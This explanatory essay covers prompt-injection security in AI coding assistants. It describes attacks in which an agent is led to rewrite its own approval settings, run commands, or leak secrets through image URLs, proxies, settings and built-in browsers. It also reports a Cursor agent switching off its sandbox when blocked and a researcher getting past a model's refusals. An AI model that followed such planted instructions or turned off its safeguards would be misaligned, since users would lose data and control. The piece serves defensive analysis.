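When a user clicks "don't ask again", the tool has to save that decision. Copilot CLI, GitHub's terminal assistant, writes it to a file in the user's home folder, along with the project it covers, according to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*. VS Code adds lasting approvals of commands and websites to the user's own settings. Claude Code usually saves an approved command inside the project, in a personal file that it keeps out of version control so that the approval doesn't spread to other people's copies.

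That personal file is one of four places from which Claude Code reads its rules, and Anthropic treats them differently:

| Place | Who normally writes it | Effect in an unfamiliar project |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's managed settings | An administrator | Override all the others |
| Settings in the user's home folder | The user | Apply as usual, since a repository can't supply them |
| Personal file inside the project | Claude Code, when the user approves something | Allow rules apply at once, unless the file came with the repository |
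| Shared file inside the project | The project's authors | Deny and ask rules apply at once, but allow rules wait until the user trusts the folder |

It makes sense to treat a stranger's allow rules more strictly than their deny rules, because an allow rule removes a check that protects the user, while a deny rule can make the agent less useful.

Before version 2.1.257, a settings file in the project could make Claude Code start a session in the mode that skips permission prompts. Now only the user or the organisation can choose that mode.

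### When the agent can change its own rules

Approval rules protect the user from an agent that someone may have misled. They stop working if the agent, or the person misleading it, can change them. In Theia, the repository's author could turn off tool confirmation through the workspace's settings. An agent can do the same if it is allowed to edit files without asking and one of those files contains its approval rules.

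Until 2025, GitHub Copilot had a vulnerability, CVE-2025-53773, that let its agent edit project files without the user's approval. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* identifies the workspace settings file as the important one. A setting there turned off approval for every tool. An attacker whose text reached the model, for example in a source code file, could get the agent to enable that setting. VS Code reloaded the file immediately, and the agent could then run commands without asking.

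Unlike Theia's command chains, this attack did not need a repository that already contained a dangerous setting, so a user could have inspected the settings file, found nothing wrong and still been vulnerable. The hostile text could even come from an issue or a web page.

The CVE Program's official record, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), is dated 12 August 2025 and gives a severity score of 7.8 (high). It classifies the flaw as command injection and lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, up to the fix in version 17.14.12. Visual Studio is a separate program from VS Code. Outside researchers and GitHub connect the flaw to VS Code, and GitHub credits Johann Rehberger with reporting the attack on the settings file and Markus Vervier with reporting a similar one. As of the day after publication, CISA had recorded no exploitation.

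Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025), released that September, announced that VS Code's agent now has to ask before it edits sensitive files. By default, this covers common system folders, files outside the workspace and dotfiles, whose names begin with a dot and which often hold configuration. A later audit, IDEsaster, reported similar weaknesses in other editors.

### Why writing a file can run a command

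An agent with permission to edit files can cause commands to run without using the terminal, because a software project contains many files that tell other programs what to do. If the agent changes one of these files, a program that reads it later may run a command. The rules for terminal commands don't apply, because the agent asked only to edit a file.

Snowflake's *Permission modes* lists the files that, by default, an agent can't edit without explicit approval. They include editor settings, everything in the folder where Git keeps a project's history, and several kinds of package, build and project file. Most of these can cause a program to run. For instance, a package file can name scripts that run during installation, and the Git folder can hold hooks that run when the developer records a change. The developer might trigger these scripts or hooks during normal work, hours after the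 chat has ended.

A list of configuration files can't cover everything, because ordinary source code can also run before anyone has read it. Many developers use auto-reload, which restarts a program whenever one of its files changes. Cursor's *Agent Security* says that Cursor's agents save changes to disk immediately, so with auto-reload those changes might execute before the user can review them. Cursor asks for approval before an agent edits configuration files but not other workspace files. Few people would put up with approving every edit, because editing is most of what a coding agent does.

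An agent can also change a file without using the editing tool, for example by running a script. VS Code's security guide warns that the editor's approval step for sensitive files isn't guaranteed to prevent such changes, and that some automatic approval modes bypass it. When a command sends its output to a file, Claude Code checks that file against the same rules as a direct edit, but it can't do this for files that a script opens itself.

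### GitHub's review of Copilot Chat

In August 2025 GitHub published a security review of agent mode in Copilot Chat, the VS Code extension. The Stack, a technology news site, names the researcher as Michael Stepankin. He found three ways to make the agent do something harmful without the user's confirmation. In each test, he put hostile text in a GitHub issue and asked the agent about it.

Two of the attacks leaked an access token for the user's GitHub account. One used the tool that fetches web pages, which asked for approval unless the address belonged to a trusted site. The tool compared the address with a text pattern instead of properly working out which site it led to, so some outside addresses passed as trusted. The other attack used VS Code's simple built-in browser, which was meant for testing websites on the developer's own computer but also opened outside sites without asking.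 After the review, both tools asked for confirmation before opening a new address.

The remaining attack used file edits. The agent saved each edit before VS Code showed buttons to keep or undo it, so the "keep" button did nothing, though it looked like an approval step. Stepankin had the agent change how VS Code started an MCP server. The editor reloaded the configuration and launched a program he had chosen, a harmless calculator, before he could respond. GitHub considers this attack more noticeable than the others because the edit was visible on screen, but the program would already be running by the time a user noticed.

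In response, VS Code stopped the agent from editing files outside the workspace without confirmation and later added the check on sensitive files. It also let users choose which tools the model could use and required them to accept a dialog before an MCP server started. That last protection is now weaker, because servers listed in a workspace can start without a separate prompt once the user has trusted the folder.

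Stepankin found that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 could all be misled. Newer models would probably resist more of his attempts, but they wouldn't fix the flaws, which were in the editor.

GitHub described user confirmation as the primary defence against prompt injection. It expected that better models might eventually allow fewer confirmation prompts, but concluded that people need to monitor the model for now. It also recommended running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment. All three attacks in the review worked because no confirmation prompt appeared, which is good reason to check that one appears before every dangerous action. But the review did not test how people respond to these prompts.

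### How carefully people read approval prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people see so many prompts that they stop reading them.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users approve commands without reading them, because most of the commands an agent proposes are safe. If 97% were harmless, a user who read every prompt carefully would also approve 97%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They evidently read some dialogs, although people can reject a plan simply because they would rather do the work another way.

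Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with people tiring of the prompts.

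The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, since the code and the computer were not their own. Real users may well do better, but they would have to do several times better before anyone could rely on prompts as the main defence.

Many users avoid the approval prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in the mode that bypasses them. Nearly half of active users of the terminal version had written a rule to allow some terminal commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Microsoft found that people using VS Code turned on automatic approval for all tools without enough thought, and that some wrongly believed another feature required it. In version 1.104, Microsoft added a warning it called "deservedly scary-looking" and renamed the setting, so everyone who wanted automatic approval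 had to turn it on again.

A tool that prompts users too often can protect them less. Each extra prompt makes the next one a little easier to ignore, and a user who gets annoyed enough may turn them all off.

### Replacing the user with a classifier

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic first released it as an optional research preview. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August. Users who had chosen another default could keep it. According to Anthropic, auto mode later became the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, starting with version 2.1.283.

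Anthropic gave safety as the main reason, arguing that the classifier catches more dangerous commands than a typical user does. The company also wanted agents to work longer without interruption. By Anthropic's count, business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes for review.

Auto mode applies the user's rules first, but it ignores allow rules so broad that they would let the agent run anything. Claude Code then automatically permits actions that only read information and most edits inside the project. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including terminal commands and web requests. Anthropic said in March that a fast filter makes an initial decision, and the classifier reasons at more length only about the actions the filter flags. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks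 in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic has published several error rates for the classifier:

| Test | Published | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | March 2026 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | March 2026 | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | March 2026 | Missed 5.7% |
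| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | August 2026 | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company | August 2026 | Missed 12%, then 7% after improvements |

The 17% is valuable because it comes from real mistakes, but it is based on only 52 cases. With about nine misses, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to tidy up a proposed change without intending to let it overwrite the project's history.

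Anthropic could have made the classifier stricter, but it accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. The fast filter on its own missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions and 1.8% of the attempts to send data out, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, or about one in twelve.

Whether this is an improvement depends on the user. The classifier clearly did better than the testers, stopping 800 commands they had approved, while they stopped only 6 that it had let through. But in March Anthropic said that for someone who carefully reviews every action, auto mode is "arguably a regression". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

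Anthropic also looked at real sessions its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This fits the experiment but is weaker evidence, because a model graded the sessions and people may use the two modes for different kinds of work.

The evidence that auto mode protects against prompt injection is weaker than it looks. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with no extra safeguards, so the test could show almost no benefit from auto mode. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative. Attacks on it succeeded 19% of the time with full access to the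 computer and 5.8% of the time in a mode with an automatic reviewer. Some of that drop may have come from that mode's tighter limits on what the agent can reach.

Other companies have chosen more cautious defaults. VS Code offers a similar option, in which a model assesses each tool call and passes doubtful ones to the user, but Microsoft has kept manual approval as the default. Cursor describes its review classifier as a best-effort guardrail and requires approval for terminal commands by default.

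Like a stored rule, an automatic reviewer must be protected from the attacker's influence. Claude Code ignores a project's settings file if the file would turn on auto mode, and it sends edits of certain protected files, including its own configuration, to the classifier even if an allow rule covers them. Anthropic also withholds tool results from the classifier so that hostile text in a web page or source file can't influence it directly. However, the classifier does receive the contents of CLAUDE.md, and if the repository belongs to a stranger, the stranger may have written that file.

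## How displaying an answer can send data out

Approval prompts and automatic reviewers examine tool calls, but the editor displays an agent's final answer without one. Displaying an answer can also send data out, as it did in Theia, where the chat panel would fetch an image from an attacker's server.

### Why an image address can carry data

A Markdown answer gives only the address of a remote image, so the editor has to fetch the image:

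1. The editor finds the address in the model's answer.
2. It sends a request to the server named there, including the rest of the address so that the server knows what to return.
3. The server returns an image, and the editor displays it in the chat.

A request for an image sends any private data in the image's address to the server before the image appears. The part of the address after the server's name can contain data instead of identifying a stored file. A map service, for example, can read a place and a zoom level from it and draw a matching map. The server's owner decides how to interpret that text and can keep a record of every request. If an attacker's instructions get a model to include a password in the address of an image on the attacker's server, the password ends up in the attacker's records when the image is requested. The server can return a blank image, so the user may notice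 nothing.

Email has a milder version of this problem. Marketers put remote images in messages to find out who opens them, which is why many email programs can block such images. But the sender chooses the image's address before the message goes out, so it can't contain anything from the recipient's computer. An AI assistant writes the address after reading the user's files, so it can include data from them.

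Images load without the user clicking anything, because people expect them to appear by themselves. A link can carry the same data in its address, but it normally sends nothing until someone clicks it.

Tool approval doesn't prevent this either. If a developer requires approval whenever the agent opens a web page, that rule applies only to the agent's web tool. The chat panel fetches images with its own display code, so it could still send data out even if the developer turned the web tool off.

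*Cline*, a 2025 post on Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, describes how Cline, a coding agent with more than two million downloads, could leak data through images. In his test, Cline read a file of secrets and sent out its contents without asking the user. Rehberger notes that requiring approval for file reads would restrict what an attacker could bring into the conversation, but would not protect secrets already there. For example, a single image could leak an access key that a developer had pasted into the chat earlier to fix a login problem.

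### GitHub Copilot Chat in 2024

Rehberger had reported the same kind of flaw in the Copilot Chat extension for VS Code on 25 February 2024. According to Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, instructions in a source code file could make the model include in its answer an image whose address contained information from the earlier conversation. The developer only had to ask Copilot about the file. GitHub was already tracking the problem internally and confirmed a fix on 12 June.

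Accounts of the fix differ slightly. Rehberger wrote that Copilot Chat seemed to have stopped displaying Markdown images altogether. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in a note also titled *GitHub Copilot Chat*, wrote that GitHub had disabled only images from untrusted domains (a domain is the part of a web address that identifies the site). Willison's version is probably more accurate, because a summary of a GitHub bug report, reproduced in Vulners' *GitHub*, describes allowing images only from trusted domains and showing warning dialogs for links, and Rehberger himself later mentioned a list of trusted domains in VS Code.

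Willison also gave a general rule that a chat tool can leak private data if it handles both that data and untrusted text, and displays Markdown images. His list of earlier examples included ChatGPT, Google Bard and Amazon Q, so the problem and its remedy were public knowledge by mid-2024.

Developers of coding tools kept making the same mistake anyway. In June 2025, Rehberger reported it to Sourcegraph, the developer of the coding agent Amp. According to Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*, the underlying model at first refused to read and leak sensitive information, but he got around its refusals. Sourcegraph quickly fixed the flaw. Rehberger also reported the problem to Cline's developers, and he published it more than 90 days later, when they still had not fixed it. The security firm VerSprite found it in two more VS Code extensions, Continue and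 CodeGPT. Continue's developers fixed it, but CodeGPT's took no action. Theia's image flaw, CVE-2026-22551, followed in 2026.

VerSprite's *Another Day, Another Leak* offers the partial explanation that traditional developer tools did not display content generated on the fly. For years, the Markdown in an editor was mostly text that a person had written and could inspect, and displaying its images was a convenience. The same display code could become dangerous once a model was writing the text.

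### CamoLeak and the trusted proxy

In June 2025 Omer Mayraz of the security firm Legit Security found a leak in a product with much stricter controls, the version of Copilot Chat on GitHub's website. In the attack described in *CamoLeak*, the attacker's text was therefore in a hidden comment in a pull request instead of a workspace. When another user asked Copilot about the pull request, the model received that text and could also read the user's private repositories.

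An ordinary image leak would have failed because GitHub's website has a content security policy, a set of rules sent with a web page that limits which servers the browser can load content from. GitHub's policy blocks images from servers GitHub doesn't own.

Many projects show outside images in their READMEs, so GitHub runs a proxy server called Camo that fetches those images for the reader. When GitHub processes a README, it replaces each outside image address with a Camo address that includes a cryptographic signature. Camo rejects any address without a valid signature. Since a model can't produce these signatures, it shouldn't be able to make up a working address that contains private data.

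Mayraz found that requests for properly signed images could still send data through Camo to a server he controlled. A valid signature proves that GitHub generated the address at some point, but not that loading the image now is harmless. In his tests, he obtained the description of an unpublished security flaw from a private project. He also had Copilot search a user's code for cloud access keys and leak what it found. Legit Security gives the flaw Mayraz found a severity score of 9.6 (critical).

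The user's browser contacted only GitHub, so a company watching its network for connections to unfamiliar servers would probably have noticed nothing.

By 14 August 2025, GitHub had fixed the flaw by turning off all images in Copilot Chat. Press coverage began on 8 October, according to the articles listed in OECD's *GitHub Copilot Chat Vulnerability Exposes Private Code and Secrets* (2025). GitHub could presumably have tried to make the proxy stricter instead, but READMEs across the site depend on it, and few people need images in answers about code.

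### Diagrams, schemas and previews

Images are the simplest case, but editors also fetch remote content for other reasons. Editors that draw diagrams from text, such as Theia, normally use a separate component to do so. Some diagram languages allow images or links inside a diagram, so a rule that blocks images in ordinary Markdown has to cover that component too.

Editors can also send data out in a less visible way, by requesting a schema. A schema describes what a data file may contain, which lets the editor point out mistakes and suggest values. The file can include the schema's web address, and some editors download the schema automatically. A misled agent could put private data in that address, just as it could in an image address. The user might notice or even approve the change to the file without realising that the editor would then contact a server.

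HTML previews are riskier because a web page can run code. Assistants that write web pages often display them too, and they need to isolate each page from the rest of the application. ChatGPT does this with a sandbox that blocks outside connections unless the user allows them. In June 2026, OpenAI added Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that further limits outbound requests to reduce the risk of data leaks from prompt injection.

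The security firm Check Point found that pop-up windows opened from a preview could escape these limits and, in the desktop application, leak chats without a click (The Hacker News, *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction*, 2026). OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September. Another firm, Parameter Labs, found a separate flaw in the same preview component that let a shared conversation run code with access to the victim's logged-in ChatGPT session. Although ChatGPT is not a code editor, the case is relevant because a preview feature defeated Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI had designed specifically to stop data leaks.

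In some editors, the agent can open a preview or a browser. Mindgard's *The Growing Risk of AI IDEs as a Breach Vector* describes how a repository's rule file could make the agent in Trae, ByteDance's editor, read access keys and send them out through a built-in preview tool. Mindgard knew of no confirmed fix when it published. The Hacker News (2025) reports a similar problem in Google's Antigravity editor, where a hostile web page could make the agent collect passwords and code, then send them out by visiting a malicious site in the editor's browser. The agent operated the preview tool and the browser directly, so an approval rule that treated previewing and browsing as ways to send data could have covered both leaks.

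### Amazon Kiro

In December 2025, Mindgard found two data leaks in Amazon's AI code editor, Kiro, within a week of each other. In one, an ordinary image leak, a steering file (Kiro's name for a file of project instructions) could make the agent put local data in an image address. Mindgard's *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Steering File* dates the report to 8 December.

The other leak used the editor's configuration instead of an image. Mindgard's *Amazon Kiro IDE Data Exfiltration via Filename Prompt Injection* dates both its discovery and the report to 11 December. According to the vulnerability database AVID (2026), which credits it to Aaron Portnoy, the attacker put instructions in a directory's name. The agent read private files and wrote their contents into the configuration. Kiro Powers, a feature for adding packaged tools and guidance to the agent, then used that configuration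 and sent the data to the attacker's server. In Mindgard's view, the failure "occurs across the entire sequence".

Blocking images would have stopped the first leak but not the second, in which the agent only had to edit a setting. Some editors ask the user before an agent changes their settings, mainly because a setting can name a program to run. In Kiro, a setting could also cause a network request, a risk that is easier to overlook when deciding which settings to protect.

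Amazon fixed the second flaw on 15 January 2026, in version 0.8.140, five weeks after the report. The details became public on 27 August in The Hacker News' *Amazon Kiro Prompt Injection Can Exfiltrate Sensitive Data Through Kiro Powers* (2026). An Amazon spokesperson told the site that the company had addressed the flaw soon after receiving the report, and advised customers to install the latest version.

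Mindgard rated the attack easy to carry out, and it worked in both trusted and untrusted workspaces. But the user had to open the project through a workspace file, using a particular menu command, and then send the agent a message. Users who opened the folder the usual way were not exposed, which probably ruled out many potential victims. Mindgard tested the attack on Windows with version 0.7.45.

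### Built-in browsers

Many coding tools now include a browser so the agent can test a web application or read documentation without leaving the editor. On 29 October 2026, the security firm Forever Security published flaws in five of these tools under the name EMBRACE. *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, notes that Forever Security has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells monitoring for AI agents, but describes the technical details as well documented.

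An ordinary browser treats every page as potentially hostile. Zorz (2026), in *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex*, lists three rules that follow from this: a page can't run commands on the computer, a local page can't read the user's other files, and only the browser controls what appears in the address bar. Each vendor had relaxed its built-in browser so that the assistant could preview a project or read an open tab. According to Forever's Gal Weizman, one of the three rules failed in every product:

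| Product | What a hostile page could do | Status at the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Make the agent run a command after the user pressed Enter once | Fixed on 1 October |
| GitHub Copilot | Display a false web address | Fixed on 13 October |
| OpenAI Codex | Read local files and send them out | Not fixed |
| VS Code | Read local files and send them out | Not fixed |
| Claude Desktop | Read local files and send them out | No fix announced |

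The file-reading flaws are the most relevant to data leaks. In Forever's scenario, a developer asks the assistant to set up an unfamiliar project, and the assistant offers a link to a page in the project's folder. After one click, the page could read files from anywhere on the computer and send them to an outside server. VS Code and Claude Desktop had incomplete checks meant to confine local pages to the project folder, and Codex had none. On Forever's test machine, the page collected login keys and access tokens.

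Leaking data through an image takes one less click than this attack, but it can send only what the model has read and included in the image's URL. Here, the page's own code read and sent the data. Better resistance to prompt injection might therefore have made little difference, because it is normal for an assistant to link to a project's report page.

OpenAI did not reply to Forever's report of 27 July, but later told The Register, a technology news site, that it knew of the problem and was working on a solution. Microsoft declined the VS Code report because it considered workspace trust to protect the boundary. Anthropic first declined Forever's report on similar grounds, then accepted an equivalent one that another firm, Noma Security, had filed a day later. Weizman objected that developers have to trust a project before the assistant is of any use, and so "everyone just hits 'Trust'".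 He gives no figures for this, but in Theia, at least, users do have to grant trust before any AI features will work.

KIberblick recommends not opening local pages from strangers in the built-in browsers of Codex or VS Code until the vendors fix them. An ordinary browser restricts local pages much more tightly.

Cursor's flaw led the agent to run a command rather than leak data, but it also shows how an agent can get around a technical limit. Zorz reports that when Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. Whether the attack succeeded depended on the model.

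GitHub had found and fixed the Copilot flaw before Forever reported it. A false address doesn't leak data by itself, but it could lead someone to type a password into an attacker's page. The agent also received the false address, so any rule that relied on it could have produced the wrong result.

### Comparing the defences

Four defences apply to images in particular:

| Defence | Cost to the user | Main weakness |
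|---|---|---|
| Block all outside images | No remote screenshots or charts in answers | Does not cover other features that make requests |
| Allow only listed domains | Images from other sites are missing | A listed domain may pass data on |
| Ask before loading | An extra decision | The user has to recognise a suspicious address |
| Content security policy | Legitimate content may fail to load | Covers only the page it applies to, and may allow too much |

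Blocking every outside image is the most dependable of these, and it removes little of a coding assistant's usefulness because most answers about code consist of text and code. The editor can still show images already on disk, and it can turn remote images into links for users to click. Clicking a link could still leak data, which is a good reason for the warning dialogs GitHub added.

A domain list keeps some images, but someone has to decide which sites belong on it, and a site can leak data even if its owner is honest. CamoLeak worked through a domain that GitHub owned, because Camo would contact an outside server for anyone with a signed address. Other sites may redirect visitors elsewhere or let customers see requests for the images they have uploaded. A short list of servers that only return fixed images would be much safer than a list of reputable companies.

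The software also has to compare addresses with the list correctly, which Copilot Chat's web tool failed to do in GitHub's 2025 review.

Rehberger suggested, as one option, that Cline ask the user before loading an image. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, which gives some reason to doubt that people would examine an image address carefully. Many harmless addresses contain long strings of random-looking characters, so a leaked key wouldn't necessarily stand out. But an image is easier to ignore than a command. An agent waiting for permission to run a command can't continue until the user answers, whereas an editor can show a "load image" button in place of the image, as email programs do, so a user who does nothing is safe.

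With a content security policy, the browser checks each request the page makes, whatever part of the page caused it. The other three defences depend on the editor finding every image in the model's answer, and the editor might miss one produced by a diagram component. Many editors build their chat panels with web technology and can use the same protection. A policy can still fail to stop a leak. GitHub's was not strict enough to block CamoLeak's requests, which complied with it, and ChatGPT's failed in the flaw that Parameter Labs found.

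A strict policy combined with a block on outside images would probably have prevented most of the image leaks described here. It would not have stopped Kiro's second leak, because the request came from another part of the editor. Limiting network access for the whole agent could prevent more leaks, but only if the limits also applied to requests the editor makes by itself after an agent changes a file or setting.

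## Why the combined risk exceeds that of each feature

After a company fixes one feature of an AI assistant, an attacker can often use another, as happened with Kiro's two data leaks. The model connects everything it reads to everything it can do, so a new feature that gives it something to read could form an attack chain with every feature that lets it act, and vice versa.

### Counting the chains

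If one model connects an editor's m entry points to n outcomes, there are up to m × n attack chains. Each way of leaking data or running a command counts as a separate outcome. Ryciak's report to the Eclipse Foundation describes two entry points and two outcomes in Theia, and its four attack scenarios cover every possible pair.

| Situation | Entry points | Outcomes | Possible chains |
|---|---|---|---|
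| Theia as Ryciak found it | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Someone adds a third entry point | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| The developers close one entry point | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The developers close one outcome | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The developers close the shared middle | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Theia's fixes followed the last two rows. In untrusted folders, version 1.69 left two chains and version 1.71 left none.

Ordinarily, a program that displays READMEs and a program that runs build tasks have no connection until a programmer writes one, and an attacker then needs a flaw in that connection. A language model accepts any text and can request any available tool, so nobody has to write the connection. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data after reading web pages, notes that the attacker doesn't need to know what format a tool expects.

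The product m × n is an upper limit on the number of working chains, because some pairs fail. The agent that Kao and colleagues tested was much more cautious about email than about other ways of sending a file, and Theia's command chains needed a workspace setting that helped the attacker. Four chains also don't mean four times the risk, because Theia's chains all ran through the same model, and a model that refused a hostile file name in one chain would probably refuse it in another.

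The number of pairs of entry points and outcomes is more useful as a measure of what remains after a partial fix. With five of each, a company has ten features to maintain but 25 pairs to consider, and closing one outcome still leaves 20 pairs.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) divides attacks in the same way, using older terms from security engineering. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. OpenAI doubts that filters can reliably block the sources, because recognising a well-written attack is about as hard as recognising a lie.

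### Safe parts, unsafe combinations

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) formally proves that capabilities can be safe separately and unsafe together. For example, one agent might be able to read a password file but not contact anyone, while another can contact any server but not read files. Neither can leak the password, but an agent with both abilities can. The proof needs only three capabilities: the two that the agents start with and a forbidden one that they make possible together. A reviewer who checks each starting capability separately will correctly find that neither leads to the forbidden one by itself.

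The counterexample is deliberately minimal, and most engineers would accept it without a proof. It matters because companies often approve components one by one and then treat the assembled product as safe. The paper also argues that better component design can't fix this, which seems slightly too strong for code editors. A chat panel that never fetches remote images is better designed and removes one of the two abilities. But its designers would need to know about the rest of the editor to see why the change was worthwhile.

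The problem is also older than AI agents. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) traces it to McCullough's work on non-interference, the property that secret information has no effect on what outsiders can observe. Two systems that each have this property can lose it when they are connected.

### Are long chains unlikely to work?

A chain works only if every link does, so a long chain might seem too fragile to worry about. If three independent links each work half the time, the chain works with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one time in eight. (This number and the other round ones below are illustrative, not measurements.)

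Most links in these chains are deterministic. An editor that fetches every image, for example, will fetch the attacker's. If the model follows the hostile text with probability 0.3 and every other link always works, the chain succeeds with probability 0.3, however many links it has.

Repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one attack succeeds. If each attempt fails with probability 0.7, ten independent attempts would all fail with probability 0.7^10, or about 0.03, so at least one would succeed with probability about 0.97.

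The earlier test results show that an obedience rate of 0.3 is far too high for most recent models. Even the older Claude Opus 4.8 had a rate of only 5.5% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an outside benchmark of indirect prompt injection. At a rate of 0.02 per attempt, ten independent attempts would give the attacker about a 0.18 probability of succeeding at least once.

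Real attempts aren't independent, though. A text that fails against one model and editor will often fail there again for the same reason. If a text either always works or never works on a given setup, ten attempts are no better than one, and the probability of success stays at 0.3. If it never works on half of all setups and works 60% of the time on the other half, a single attempt still has a 0.3 chance of success on average, but ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success to about 0.5.

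The results quoted earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer show that the outcomes of repeated attempts were strongly dependent. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78.6% at about the eighth attempt instead of the 200th. Presumably some test scenarios were easy for attackers and others resisted almost everything. VentureBeat reports that with safeguards, the figure at 200 attempts was 57.1%.

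Dependence can also favour the attacker, who may learn from each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, adjusting their attacks as they went (discussed in Willison, 2025, *New prompt injection papers*). They got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in the original reports. Adjusting an attack is harder for someone who plants a hostile repository, because they seldom see what happens on a victim's computer, but they can install the same editor and test attacks on their own computer.

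A low average attack success rate can also hide one attack that works very well. Less than three weeks after Anthropic reported no successful attacks on its own models in auto mode, Rehberger described one that he said worked 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*.

An attack succeeds only if a developer finds the hostile repository, opens it in an affected editor with the AI features on, and sends a message. Each step is uncertain, so the risk to an average developer is much lower than the risk to someone who has already opened the folder.

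### The lethal trifecta

Several people have tried to describe the dangerous combinations in a form that developers can remember. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published on 16 June, lists three conditions:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could be used to steal data

Willison argues that an attacker can easily get an agent to hand over private data if the agent has access to that data, reads outside material, and can contact a server, and that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three. Companies usually remove the ability to contact a server, because an assistant without private data or outside material is much less useful. This blocks the leak, but attackers can still reach the assistant through outside material, so the next feature that can contact a server may make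 the old attack chains work again.

Theia's image chains meet all three conditions. The workspace and the conversation contain private data, the template or file name is untrusted content, and the image request is external communication. The command chains could be dangerous even if the agent met only the untrusted-content condition, because a command can wipe a disk without reading private data or contacting anyone. Willison acknowledged this in November 2025, writing that the trifecta covers only data theft and that prompt injection has other, "even nastier" risks.

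The third condition can also be hard to recognise. In May 2026, one of Willison's *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* described a leak in Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's assistant for office work. The assistant could send email to the user's own inbox without approval, and the email could contain remote images, so data could leave when the user opened it. A reviewer who looked only at the assistant might reasonably have concluded that it couldn't contact outsiders, because nobody else received these emails.

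The trifecta is better as a warning about coding assistants than as a way to compare them, because nearly all of them can read source code, receive text from strangers and use the network. Its conditions are also yes-or-no, so they don't distinguish an assistant whose model follows 5% of hostile instructions from one whose model follows 0.1%.

Some people at Anthropic think a good enough model and reviewer make the combination acceptable. Thariq Shihipar wrote that the company should have called its August post on auto mode "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison replied that he would love to believe it but wanted more independent confirmation. He agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people for approval, but he has long held that a defence that stops 99% of attacks is a failure, because attackers will look for the other 1%. Given Rehberger's result, this caution seems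 justified.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, builds on the trifecta and covers more kinds of harm. It says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
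- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

Changing state means altering something, such as a file or a database. An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't work autonomously, and needs at least human approval or another reliable check.

The rule covers Theia's command chains as well as its data chains, because running a command can change state (C) and a developer's computer is a sensitive system (B). But the rule is hard to satisfy in an untrusted workspace. Meta describes an internal coding agent that avoids property A by filtering everything it reads by author, but a developer who wants help with a stranger's code can't filter that code out. The developer can remove B by running the agent in an isolated environment that contains nothing valuable. Otherwise, they have to restrict C or rely on approval.

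Willison liked the rule but objected that a diagram in the original post marked the combination of A and C as "safe". An agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B could make changes only somewhere unimportant, such as a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

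Ayzenberg's answer is consistent, but it makes the rule depend heavily on how people interpret B. Someone who thinks of B mainly as private data could approve an agent that has no access to secrets but can still break a live website.

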